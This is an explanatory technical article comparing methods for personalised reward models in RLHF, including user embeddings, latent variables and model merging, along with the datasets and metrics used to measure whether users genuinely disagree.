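# Personalised reward models: user embeddings, latent variables and merged preference dimensions compared

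## Why one reward model does not fit everyone

A reward model scores an AI system's response by predicting how much a person would prefer it. Developers use these scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The usual training procedure uses one reward model for all users, but some people want a full explanation and others want two lines, so a single score cannot be right for both. Personalised reward models are meant to let the score, or the policy trained on it, vary with the person.

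### How preference training works

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's choices between responses and fit a reward model to those choices. Last, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, such as training on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In Lambert's account, human preferences now largely shape the style of responses. People probably differ in the styles they prefer.

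Reward models are trained on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person chose. Some annotation forms offer a graded scale from slight to strong preference, but Lambert notes that even then training commonly reduces the answer to a win or a loss, so slight and strong preferences count the same. The chosen response may also be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating these records as ground truth, because annotators work under time pressure, their culture influences their judgments, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

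To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. Write $r(A)$ for the reward of response A. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

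The reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. For each comparison, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, which has no term for the person who made the choice. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

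The third step trains the policy, written $\pi$, to earn high rewards without straying far from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $y$ is a response that the policy writes, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the penalty is there. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto single high-scoring answers. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

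$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A small $\beta$ makes that growth steep.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

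Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows that if a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, so developers can replace the rewards with these log-ratios and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Lambert reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use it extensively because it is simple. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so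 everything below about disagreement also applies to it.

### Ten users and one score

Suppose ten users each compare a detailed answer with a brief one. Seven always choose the detailed answer, and three always choose the brief one. The loss is lowest when the fitted probability of choosing the detailed answer equals the observed share, 0.7, which requires a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. With a five-to-five split, the gap would be zero, and the reward model would carry no information about length even though all ten users have firm preferences about it.

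The effect of a 0.85 reward gap on the policy depends on $\beta$ and on the starting model. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of a detailed answer are the starting odds multiplied by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model writes detailed and brief answers equally often, the policy writes detailed answers 70% of the time with $\beta = 1$, about 84% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.98% with $\beta = 0.1$. The two smaller values are realistic, since *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used both in its experiments. At 0.1, all ten users almost always get the detailed answer. Best-of-n selection can favour detailed answers even more strongly. With sixteen samples from the same starting model, a brief answer would reach the user about once in 65,000 prompts.

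With no penalty, a 51-to-49 split in preferences is enough for the policy to give the majority's answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this extreme case preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With the penalty, the policy reproduces the reward model's split only if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability, which real starting models rarely do. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model tended to put nearly all the probability on one of the two responses. They suspect this happens because the responses differ in length, since each added word lowers a text's probability. When they replaced the penalty with one that favours varied output, the mismatch between policy and reward model fell by 29% on Llama and 41%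 on OPT.

Even a policy that matched the users' preferences exactly, answering at length 70% of the time, would do little for the ten users. It would vary the length at random, when the length should depend on who is asking. Its answers would suit each of the seven users who prefer long answers 70% of the time and each of the three who prefer short ones 30% of the time, which comes to 58% overall. Always answering at length would raise the overall figure to 70%.

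Li and colleagues tested a similar case. They took pairs of Reddit post summaries that ten annotators had compared and simulated a conflict in which seven annotators prefer the longer summary and three the shorter. A model trained with ordinary DPO on all 23,299 comparisons together ranked the summaries correctly 75% of the time for the seven and 25% of the time for the three. A model that had fully learned the majority's rule would have scored 100% and 0%, so the conflicting labels reduced accuracy for the majority too.

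Li and colleagues also prove two lemmas about the general case. The first is that if the reward model can take any values, the probability it gives to one response being preferred over another equals the share of people who preferred that response. They describe this as majority voting, because a system that then picks the higher-scoring response gives everybody the majority's choice. The other lemma is that when the population consists of a majority and a minority group, the fitted probability is the average of the two groups' probabilities, weighted by size. If the majority makes up a share $m$ of the population and the groups' probabilities differ by $d$, the fitted probability is off by $m \times d$ for the minority and $(1-m) \times d$ for the majority. Among the ten users $d$ is 1, so the errors are 0.7 and 0.3. The minority's error grows with the majority's share, so with nine users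 against one the errors would be 0.9 and 0.1.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, with more than two responses, the Bradley–Terry reward ranks them by Borda count, which scores each candidate by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose seven users rank four answers from longest to shortest, and three others use the same order but put the longest last. The longest answer beats each of the others 70% of the time, so its average is 0.7. The second longest beats the longest only 30% of the time but always beats the other two, so its average is 0.77. The second longest therefore gets the highest reward, although seven of the ten users prefer the longest.

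Neither rule accounts for how much a person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot used mostly by applicants from richer families. Most of them choose responses that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training removes advice that a few applicants badly need. They also prove that no method given only anonymous comparisons can always identify which response does more good on average. They acknowledge that the opposite policy, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

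A single reward model can fit a user badly on several qualities. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, so the model is wrong for them on all three. If 70% of people hold the majority view on each quality, and the three are independent, only 34% hold it on all of them.

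A shared reward can still be useful for factuality and safety, where Li and colleagues grant that uniform preferences may be a reasonable assumption. They object to extending that assumption to matters such as style.

### Noise and disagreement

The 0.7 in the example could also arise if all ten people lean towards detail and each chooses it seven times in ten. That variation is noise, because each person answers inconsistently. Disagreement means that people differ from one another, though each may be perfectly consistent. More comparisons make the estimate of a single reward more precise, but that reward is right for everyone only if the variation is noise. If people disagree, it is an average that may not match anyone's preferences.

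The Bradley–Terry formula allows for noise because it predicts probabilities. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, object to the further assumption that all the choices come from a single reward function. Some statistical models give each annotator a "rationality" parameter that multiplies the reward gap. Its value is near zero for a careless annotator and high for a reliable one. But as long as the values are positive, every annotator still leans towards the same response, so the parameter cannot describe the three users who want brevity. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes the related criticism that one number per annotator, fixed across all contexts, leaves too much out.

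Telling noise from disagreement requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues built an early method, distributional preference learning, for data without that information. Its reward model outputs a spread of possible scores for each response, for instance a mean and a standard deviation, and the spread is wide for responses on which choices conflict. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% when they trained on harmlessness alone, and 53% when they mixed the two without labels.

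The spread can also help a reward model avoid harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom of its spread reduced this to 13% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

The method detects that choices conflict, but it does not show who holds which view and, as Poddar and colleagues point out, it cannot predict the reward for a particular user. A wide spread also does not prove that people disagree, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count a person's own inconsistency among the hidden causes of variation.

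### Ways to make the model depend on the person

The main families of methods differ in what they record about a user.

A user embedding is a learned list of numbers that represents one user, and the model takes it as input together with the prompt. Li and colleagues learn the embeddings jointly with the language model, using a version of DPO adapted to users.

Other methods learn a few reward functions that all users share and describe each person by a set of weights on them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) groups several recent methods under this pattern.

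A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, in this case a user's preferences. A second network estimates it from a handful of that user's comparisons. Poddar and colleagues use variational inference to train this network together with the reward model.

Model merging trains a separate model for each preference dimension, a named quality such as brevity or friendliness on which people differ. Averaging the models' weights in proportions that suit a user gives that user a single model.

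A full copy of a large model for every quality or every user would be expensive, so developers often keep the large model fixed and train adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At the rank of eight that Li and colleagues use, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers added to its 16.8 million fixed ones. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes methods that keep a separate adapter for each user.

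These families differ in which model they personalise. Merging usually combines policies, so the merged model generates responses rather than scoring them. Embeddings and latent variables can condition either a reward model or a policy. Li and colleagues attach the embedding to the policy. Poddar and colleagues condition the reward model on the latent variable and, in simulated robot tasks, also train a policy that takes the same variable as input. A personalised reward model affects what a user reads only when someone trains a policy on it or uses it to select among responses.

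## Checking that the data contain disagreement worth modelling

Before choosing a method, a developer should check whether the users in the data disagree, and whether each user is consistent enough for a model to learn how they differ from the others. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes four measures for this and applies them to three datasets.

### Measuring disagreement

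- The contested share is the percentage of comparisons on which at least one user chooses differently from the others.
- The highly contested share is the percentage on which at least 30% of users go against the majority.
- Agreement with the majority is the percentage of comparisons on which a given user's choice matches the majority vote. Dong and colleagues call anyone below 50% a minority user.
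- Consistency is how reliably a user makes the same choice when the same or a similar comparison comes up again.

The first two figures depend on the number of users. Adding a user can raise the contested share but cannot lower it, and a 30% threshold requires at least two dissenters among five users but three among eight.

Only the consistency of each user's choices separates disagreement from noise. In the earlier group, where seven users want detail and three want brevity, every comparison is highly contested. But ten identical, noisy users who each choose detail 70% of the time would also produce a contested vote 97% of the time and a highly contested one about 62% of the time. When asked again, the divided users repeat every choice, while the noisy users repeat theirs only 58% of the time. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends observing people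 repeatedly to separate disagreement between people from change within one person.

### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of a single shared reward model and the highest accuracy that users' own consistency allows. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the user chose. For the seven-to-three group, a shared model can be right 70% of the time and the maximum is 100%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. For the ten noisy users, the shared model is also right 70% of the time, but no model could do better, so the gap is zero.

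The ceiling on a model's accuracy is usually somewhat higher than the rate at which people repeat their choices. A user who picks the response they prefer 90% of the time will repeat a choice 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a model that always predicted the preferred response would be right 90% of the time. If some comparisons are harder for the user than others, a repeat rate of 82% implies a ceiling between 82% and 90%.

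The shared model's score, which sets the lower end of the gap, may be low because the model is small or has seen little data. A better shared model would then close part of the gap. The majority vote is a cleaner baseline when all users judge the same comparisons, because no shared model can do better on average across users than one that always picks the majority's choice. Only personalisation can close the gap above that baseline.

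### Three datasets compared

Dong and colleagues report these figures:

| Dataset | Users | Contested | Highly contested | Agreement with majority | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 100% by design |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | not measured |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 100% by design |

Jang and colleagues created P-SOUPS in 2023 by prompting a language model to write responses for users with opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style, so the disagreement is deliberate. The majority vote predicts each of the six users' choices little better than chance, which leaves a personalised model 41 to 49 percentage points of possible improvement. Researchers can use P-SOUPS to test whether a method separates users with opposite preferences, but not to estimate how often real users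 have them.

Reddit TL;DR consists of Reddit posts, each with two summaries that human annotators compared. Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had labelled the most. All five agree on about half of the comparisons, and a shared model that always matched the majority would agree with each of them 81–87% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%. If it doesn't, personalisation could add only three to nine percentage points.

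Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as its users, each of which prefers the response it scores higher. It also blends these models to produce more users. On 71% of the comparisons, only one or two of the eight disagree with the majority. Much of that disagreement comes from one user, which agrees with the majority 33% of the time. A shared model can have good average accuracy while doing worse than chance for that user, so developers should check accuracy for each user.

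In Dong and colleagues' experiments, personalised methods gained most on P-SOUPS and least on TL;DR, as the measures would predict.

### Datasets from real people

Much of the work with real users relies on PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on any subject and others on their values or on a controversy. They saw up to four responses and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a profile of the participant.

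All PRISM participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The models were told to answer in under 50 words, so the data contain little evidence about who prefers long answers. Everyone wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same comparison and it is impossible to compute a contested share. PRISM is still a standard test. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, evaluates its method only on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR.

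Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among datasets that lack stable user identifiers or rich information about users. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, nevertheless used a release of 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, about two and a half each. They kept users with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model rated as open to personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. That left 131 users with a median of seven comparisons. The same filters left 723 users in PRISM, with a median of 22. Disagreement among language models is only a stand-in for disagreement among people, since no second person had judged these pairs.

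*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a much larger human dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM counted the same way. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can compute contested shares for real people.

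Zhang and colleagues also found that disagreement depends on which responses people can choose between. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, using responses written to express different values. A person who mentions a loss, for instance, might want religious comfort or a secular reply. Preferences varied widely within every country, but responses from language models varied far less. When a model generated four responses independently, as is usual, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised this to 60%. A low contested share may therefore mean that the responses were too alike, even when people's preferences differ. Community Alignment uses the more varied responses, so it probably contains more disagreement than users would show over a chatbot's ordinary output.

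Some datasets record several votes on each pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that three to five annotators rated each response pair in HelpSteer2. The first release of HelpSteer2 gave only average scores, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual annotations. Individual votes are enough to compute the share of contested pairs, but they help with personalisation only if a developer can tell which votes came from the same annotator.

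### How consistent people are

For PRISM-X, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each participant talked with four models at once, rated them from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The top-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. People's general preferences seem steadier than their individual judgments. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

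Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They then classified 44 inconsistent pairs with identical content. They judged that the content gave no basis for a preference in 57% of these pairs, and that there were two reasonable ways to judge it in another 32%, as when a neutral answer about a celebrity could seem either balanced or evasive.

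Averaging does not always remove the effect of this inconsistency. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Consistent annotators may also interpret the instructions differently. One may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would pass a repeat test while answering different questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the instructions before personalising anything.

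Weak preferences are especially unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat their judgments after three days. When participants had first called a response only slightly better, they changed their choices so often that the study tested its models only on strong preferences. Ordinary reward-model training still gives weak preferences full weight.

### Simulated users

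Poddar and colleagues built two simulated datasets because realistic data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale. One of them, UltraFeedback-P, starts from UltraFeedback, a set of responses that an AI system scored on four attributes, including helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user prefers the response that scores higher on that user's chosen attribute. One version has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and another has four. They removed the comparisons on which all users agree. In the two-user version, the users therefore disagree on every remaining comparison, so a single model shared by both cannot average better than 50% accuracy.

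Their other dataset, Pets, has two users who rank four kinds of animal. The users agree on the best and the worst but order the middle two differently, so they disagree on only one of the six possible pairs. A second version, Pets (Divergent), keeps only the comparisons on which they disagree.

Simulated choices can also appear under the name of a human dataset. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes PERSONA, which extends PRISM by using language models as judges. Readers of a result "on PRISM" should check whether people or language models made the choices.

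Each user in P-SOUPS, Personal-LLM, UltraFeedback-P and Pets follows a fixed rule that always gives the same choice between the same two responses. This makes every personalised method look better than it would with people. The maximum accuracy is 100%, no answer misleads the method about the user, and a method that copes badly with contradictory answers does not score lower as a result. The task is also easier when there are few rules. On the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, a method only has to work out which of two rules produced the answers.

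Poddar and colleagues added noise to such data by flipping some of the answers from which their method infers a user's preferences. The method still beat the unpersonalised models with 25% of the answers flipped. But random flips are an easier test than the one-sided inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in people.

Language models that simulate users have different faults. Kirk, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the profile of each PRISM-X participant and had it rank four models. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when it judged the participant's own conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held the conversations itself. In the second setting, it ranked the model listed first in its input as best 44.9% of the time and the model listed last as best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. The simulated users also resembled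 one another far more than the real ones did. They did rank the four models in the right order of overall popularity, so they may be adequate for comparing models across a population. But they are poor evidence that a model suits a particular person, though newer simulators may do better than GPT-4o.

Dong and colleagues defend simulated datasets as controlled tests of how methods respond to different kinds of disagreement. That is reasonable, but the size of a gain on simulated users does not predict the gain for real users.

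### What to record

Each choice needs a pseudonymous identifier for the person who made it, and that identifier must stay the same across sessions. Each person also needs to make enough comparisons for both training and testing. If someone makes only seven comparisons, three or four are left for testing, which is too few to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time.

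Some prompts should go to many people with the same responses, because measuring contested shares and agreement with the majority requires that overlap. The responses should differ in ways that users might care about. People can write the remaining prompts themselves, which better shows what they actually ask.

To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing some items again in a later session, rewording a few of them, and randomising the order of the responses. They suggest that even a small repeated subset would be informative. Without one, researchers can only guess the highest accuracy a personalised model could reach, as is still the case for Reddit TL;DR.

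## Learning an embedding for each user

When a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can give the model a learned embedding for each person. Li and colleagues call their version personalised RLHF (P-RLHF). It can produce a personalised reward model, but their main experiments use personalised DPO, which trains the policy directly. Either way, everyone uses the same large model, and only a short block of its input changes with the user.

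### From a user identifier to a soft prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one in a table. In models of six to eight billion parameters, the size used in most of these experiments, each list typically has 4,096 numbers. P-RLHF adds a second table with an entry for each user. For user 7, the model might look up ten lists of 4,096 numbers and place them before the lists for the prompt. It then processes the whole sequence as if the prompt began with ten extra tokens.

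These ten lists are a soft prompt. They don't have to correspond to words, so training can set them to whatever values best predict user 7's choices. In an early version, Li and colleagues started each list as a copy of the numbers for a randomly chosen word, because training converged faster that way than from random values.

Some datasets also include text about the user, such as their age or a few sentences on how an assistant should behave. The model looks up the usual embeddings for this text and puts them before the prompt too. The text is the explicit part of the user's embedding. The soft prompt is the implicit part, and it can capture preferences that the user reveals through their choices but never wrote down. For example, someone who asks only for "accurate answers" may also keep rejecting replies that lecture them.

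A user who has written nothing gets only the soft prompt. An unseen user has no entry in the table, so they get a generic soft prompt stored under the identifier 0.

### Two ways to build the soft prompt

The individual version gives user $u$ the soft prompt

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u.$$

All users share $e_0$, which is also the generic soft prompt for unseen users. The offset $o_u$ captures what distinguishes each user. In the earlier group of ten users, the offsets of the seven who want detail would push the model towards long answers, and the offsets of the other three would push it towards brief ones.

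The cluster version builds each user's soft prompt from $K$ shared ones:

$$e_u = V w_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, v_k.$$

The components $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are complete soft prompts that all users share, and $w_u$ is a list of $K$ weights for one user. If a user's weights are all zero except for a single 1, that user belongs to one cluster. In general, the weights blend the components, so two users can both prefer brevity but differ on formality.

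The individual version allows any user to differ from the rest in any way. The cluster version assumes that mixtures of a few patterns can describe everyone's preferences, so it will work badly for a user whose preferences fit no mixture.

### Storage and data for each user

Ten soft tokens of 4,096 numbers each add up to 40,960 numbers per user, or about 82 kB at two bytes per number. A million users would need about 82 GB. In the cluster version with $K = 10$, each user needs ten numbers, or 20 bytes, so a million users would need 20 MB. The developer also stores one copy of the shared components, which contain 409,600 numbers and take up less than a megabyte.

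Both are small compared with a separate adapter for every user. A rank-eight adapter for a single matrix is larger than ten soft tokens, and adapters usually cover several matrices in every layer. But the soft prompts depend on the model they were trained with, so a developer who replaces the model has to train them again.

The larger problem is usually a lack of data. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information. Twenty-two comparisons from one person provide at most 22 bits, which is very little for choosing 40,960 numbers. Learning ten weights is more realistic. Xie and colleagues point out that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from, and that methods can get around this by using groups of users with similar preferences.

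User embeddings also add little computation when the model runs. The model has to process a user's tokens every time it answers, and Kirk and colleagues compared ten soft tokens with written descriptions of the same users, which took 175 tokens for demographic details and 581 for a fuller profile.

### The personalised loss

Personalised DPO uses each comparison twice, once with the identifier of the person who made the choice and once with the generic identifier. Write the policy's log-ratio for a response as

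$$\rho(y, u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

As in ordinary DPO, this acts as the reward. With $y_+$ for the chosen response, $y_-$ for the rejected one and $u_0$ for the generic user, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(\rho(y_+, u) - \rho(y_-, u)\big) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(\rho(y_+, u_0) - \rho(y_-, u_0)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is specific to the user. It falls when the policy, given user 7's soft prompt, shifts probability towards the response that user 7 chose. The second term does not depend on who made the choice, so it trains the generic soft prompt on all users' choices. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5.

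The second term gives new users a usable default by training the model to predict choices from the generic soft prompt alone. The model learns the pooled preference this way, so a new user gets roughly what the majority wants. Without this term ($\alpha = 1$), the individual version trains only the sums $e_0 + o_u$. Adding some amount to $e_0$ and subtracting it from every offset would leave every known user's soft prompt unchanged, so the data do not determine what $e_0$ does by itself. In the cluster version, the generic user's weights would get no training.

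The reward-model version replaces the log-ratios with the output of a reward model $r(x, y, u)$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+, u) - r(x, y_-, u)\big) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+, u_0) - r(x, y_-, u_0)\big)\Big].$$

Here the soft prompt goes before both the prompt and the response, and a final layer turns the model's last internal state into a score. The soft prompt influences how the model processes each response, so it can change the difference between two responses' scores. If the final layer merely added a number computed from the embedding, that number would be the same for both responses and would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Li and colleagues also describe an alternative in which the embedding replaces the final layer and multiplies the last internal state, so that the user's numbers act as weights on shared features of the response.

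### Ten annotators and a rule about length

The first experiment is the simulated conflict over Reddit summaries described earlier, in which seven annotators prefer longer summaries and three prefer shorter ones. Ordinary DPO was right 75% of the time for the first group and 25% for the second. Personalised DPO with individual soft prompts raised these figures to 89% and 94%. The cluster version with five components did equally well, and both versions stayed above 90% overall when Li and colleagues increased the number of annotators to 40.

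They also changed parts of the method to see which ones matter. Using one soft token instead of ten lowered accuracy across the ten annotators only from 91% to 89%. Removing the shared vector $e_0$ had about the same effect. Setting $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy to 94%, but accuracy for unseen annotators fluctuated wildly during training, as one would expect when nothing constrains the generic soft prompt.

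With only two components, the cluster version fell to 73% overall and 51% for the minority. Li and colleagues explain that more components allow more flexibility. But two components should be enough to represent two rules, so the problem was probably in training. That model also improved much more slowly than the others. A developer may therefore need more components than there are kinds of user.

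The policy's own summaries were more extreme than these accuracies suggest. For the users who always chose the shorter summary, it generated empty ones. In one sense this is a success, because the model learned these users' preference for brevity from their choices alone, and an empty summary is the shortest possible.

The result also shows the risk of over-optimising. Each choice was between two non-empty summaries, so the data contained no evidence that anyone would accept an empty one. The simulation had also replaced every annotator's judgment with the length rule, so the soft prompt could not learn to balance brevity against accuracy or usefulness. Real choices would contain some evidence that those qualities matter, but a user who usually picks the shorter answer could still get answers shorter than they want. Accuracy on held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, because it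 was 94% for the users who received empty summaries, so developers need to read what the policy writes for each kind of user.

### The same annotators' real choices

Li and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2024 and last revised it that December. An earlier version of the paper tested the method on the ten annotators' actual choices, and the gains were much smaller. All figures below are accuracies for the individual version with $\alpha = 0.5$.

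| Test | Annotators | Ordinary | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated length rule, DPO | Seen | 58.91% | 91.04% |
| | Unseen | 55.37% | 55.34% |
| Real choices, DPO | Seen | 60.48% | 61.33% |
| | Unseen | 60.99% | 61.97% |
| Real choices, reward model | Seen | 60.27% | 61.72% |
| | Unseen | 59.20% | 60.65% |

On real choices, the personalised reward model gained 1.45 percentage points both for the annotators it had trained on and for unseen annotators, who all received the generic soft prompt. Personalised DPO shows a similar pattern. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model learned individual tastes, since people without their own embedding benefited just as much. Li and colleagues interpret the gain for unseen annotators as a sign that the method learns shared preferences better. That may be right, but differences this small could also come from chance variation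 between training runs.

The results on real choices do support keeping the second term. With $\alpha = 1$, the personalised reward model fell to 58.59% for seen annotators, below the ordinary one. The user-specific term is enough on its own when every user follows a perfect rule, but it overfits with real people, and training on the pooled choices reduces that overfitting.

These tests used one soft token and a lower learning rate than the simulation, so the two are not exactly comparable. But one token did nearly as well as ten on the simulated rule. The more likely explanation is that these annotators agree too often for personalisation to add much, as Dong and colleagues' measures for the same dataset suggest.

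### Six opposite profiles

The users in P-SOUPS disagree much more. The six simulated users form three pairs with opposite preferences. One pair differs on difficulty (answers an elementary school pupil could understand, or ones only a PhD student in the field could follow), one on detail (concise answers or full background), and one on tone (friendly and witty, or unfriendly). GPT-4 made the choices for all six. Li and colleagues gave each user a number and trained a policy with personalised DPO, starting from Tulu-7B, an open language model from 2023.

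The personalised policy won about 90% of comparisons against models with no information about the user. Those models are easy to beat, because a single style cannot suit two users with opposite preferences. The policy also won about 70% of comparisons against a model that was told the preference in words. The embedding therefore captured more from the user's choices than the competing model could get from a plain instruction.

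This is partly because each profile had between 8,239 and 9,356 comparisons, hundreds of times as many as a typical PRISM participant and far more than any ordinary user will provide. A better language model would also follow a written preference more closely, which would narrow the gap. The experiment shows that a soft prompt can store a clear and consistent style given thousands of examples, but it provides little evidence of how much a soft prompt could learn from 20 choices by one person.

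### The PRISM result

The third experiment uses real people's choices. Li and colleagues trained on conversations from PRISM and held out some users entirely. All models received text about the user, including their demographic details and stated preferences, so the comparison measures what the soft prompt adds to that text. As the judge, GPT-4o received a user's details, their reasons for earlier choices and examples of those choices, then predicted which response the user would prefer.

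Three personalised versions beat ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of samples, or 60% to 65% when counted by user. In 61% to 62% of samples, they also beat the responses that participants had originally chosen, while ordinary DPO did so in only 42%.

The test set had 76 samples, so the win rates of the three versions correspond to 47, 49 and 50 wins. Li and colleagues conclude that the cluster version performs best on PRISM, but a difference of at most three wins is too small to show that. The advantage over ordinary DPO is also uncertain. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 73% for the lowest win rate and from 55% to 76% for the highest. The true uncertainty is larger because the samples came from only 20 users, about four each.

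Ties make the win rates harder to interpret because each tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. The lowest of the three results, 47 out of 76, could come from two models with 29 wins each and 18 ties. The highest could also come from equally good models if there were 24 ties. Each result shows an advantage only if there were fewer ties than that. It is more certain that ordinary DPO did worse than the original responses, since it scored 42% even with ties counted as wins.

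Ten of the 20 users were also unseen. Their responses came from the generic soft prompt and the text about them. The reported figures combine these users with the seen ones, so the result does not isolate the benefit of an individual embedding.

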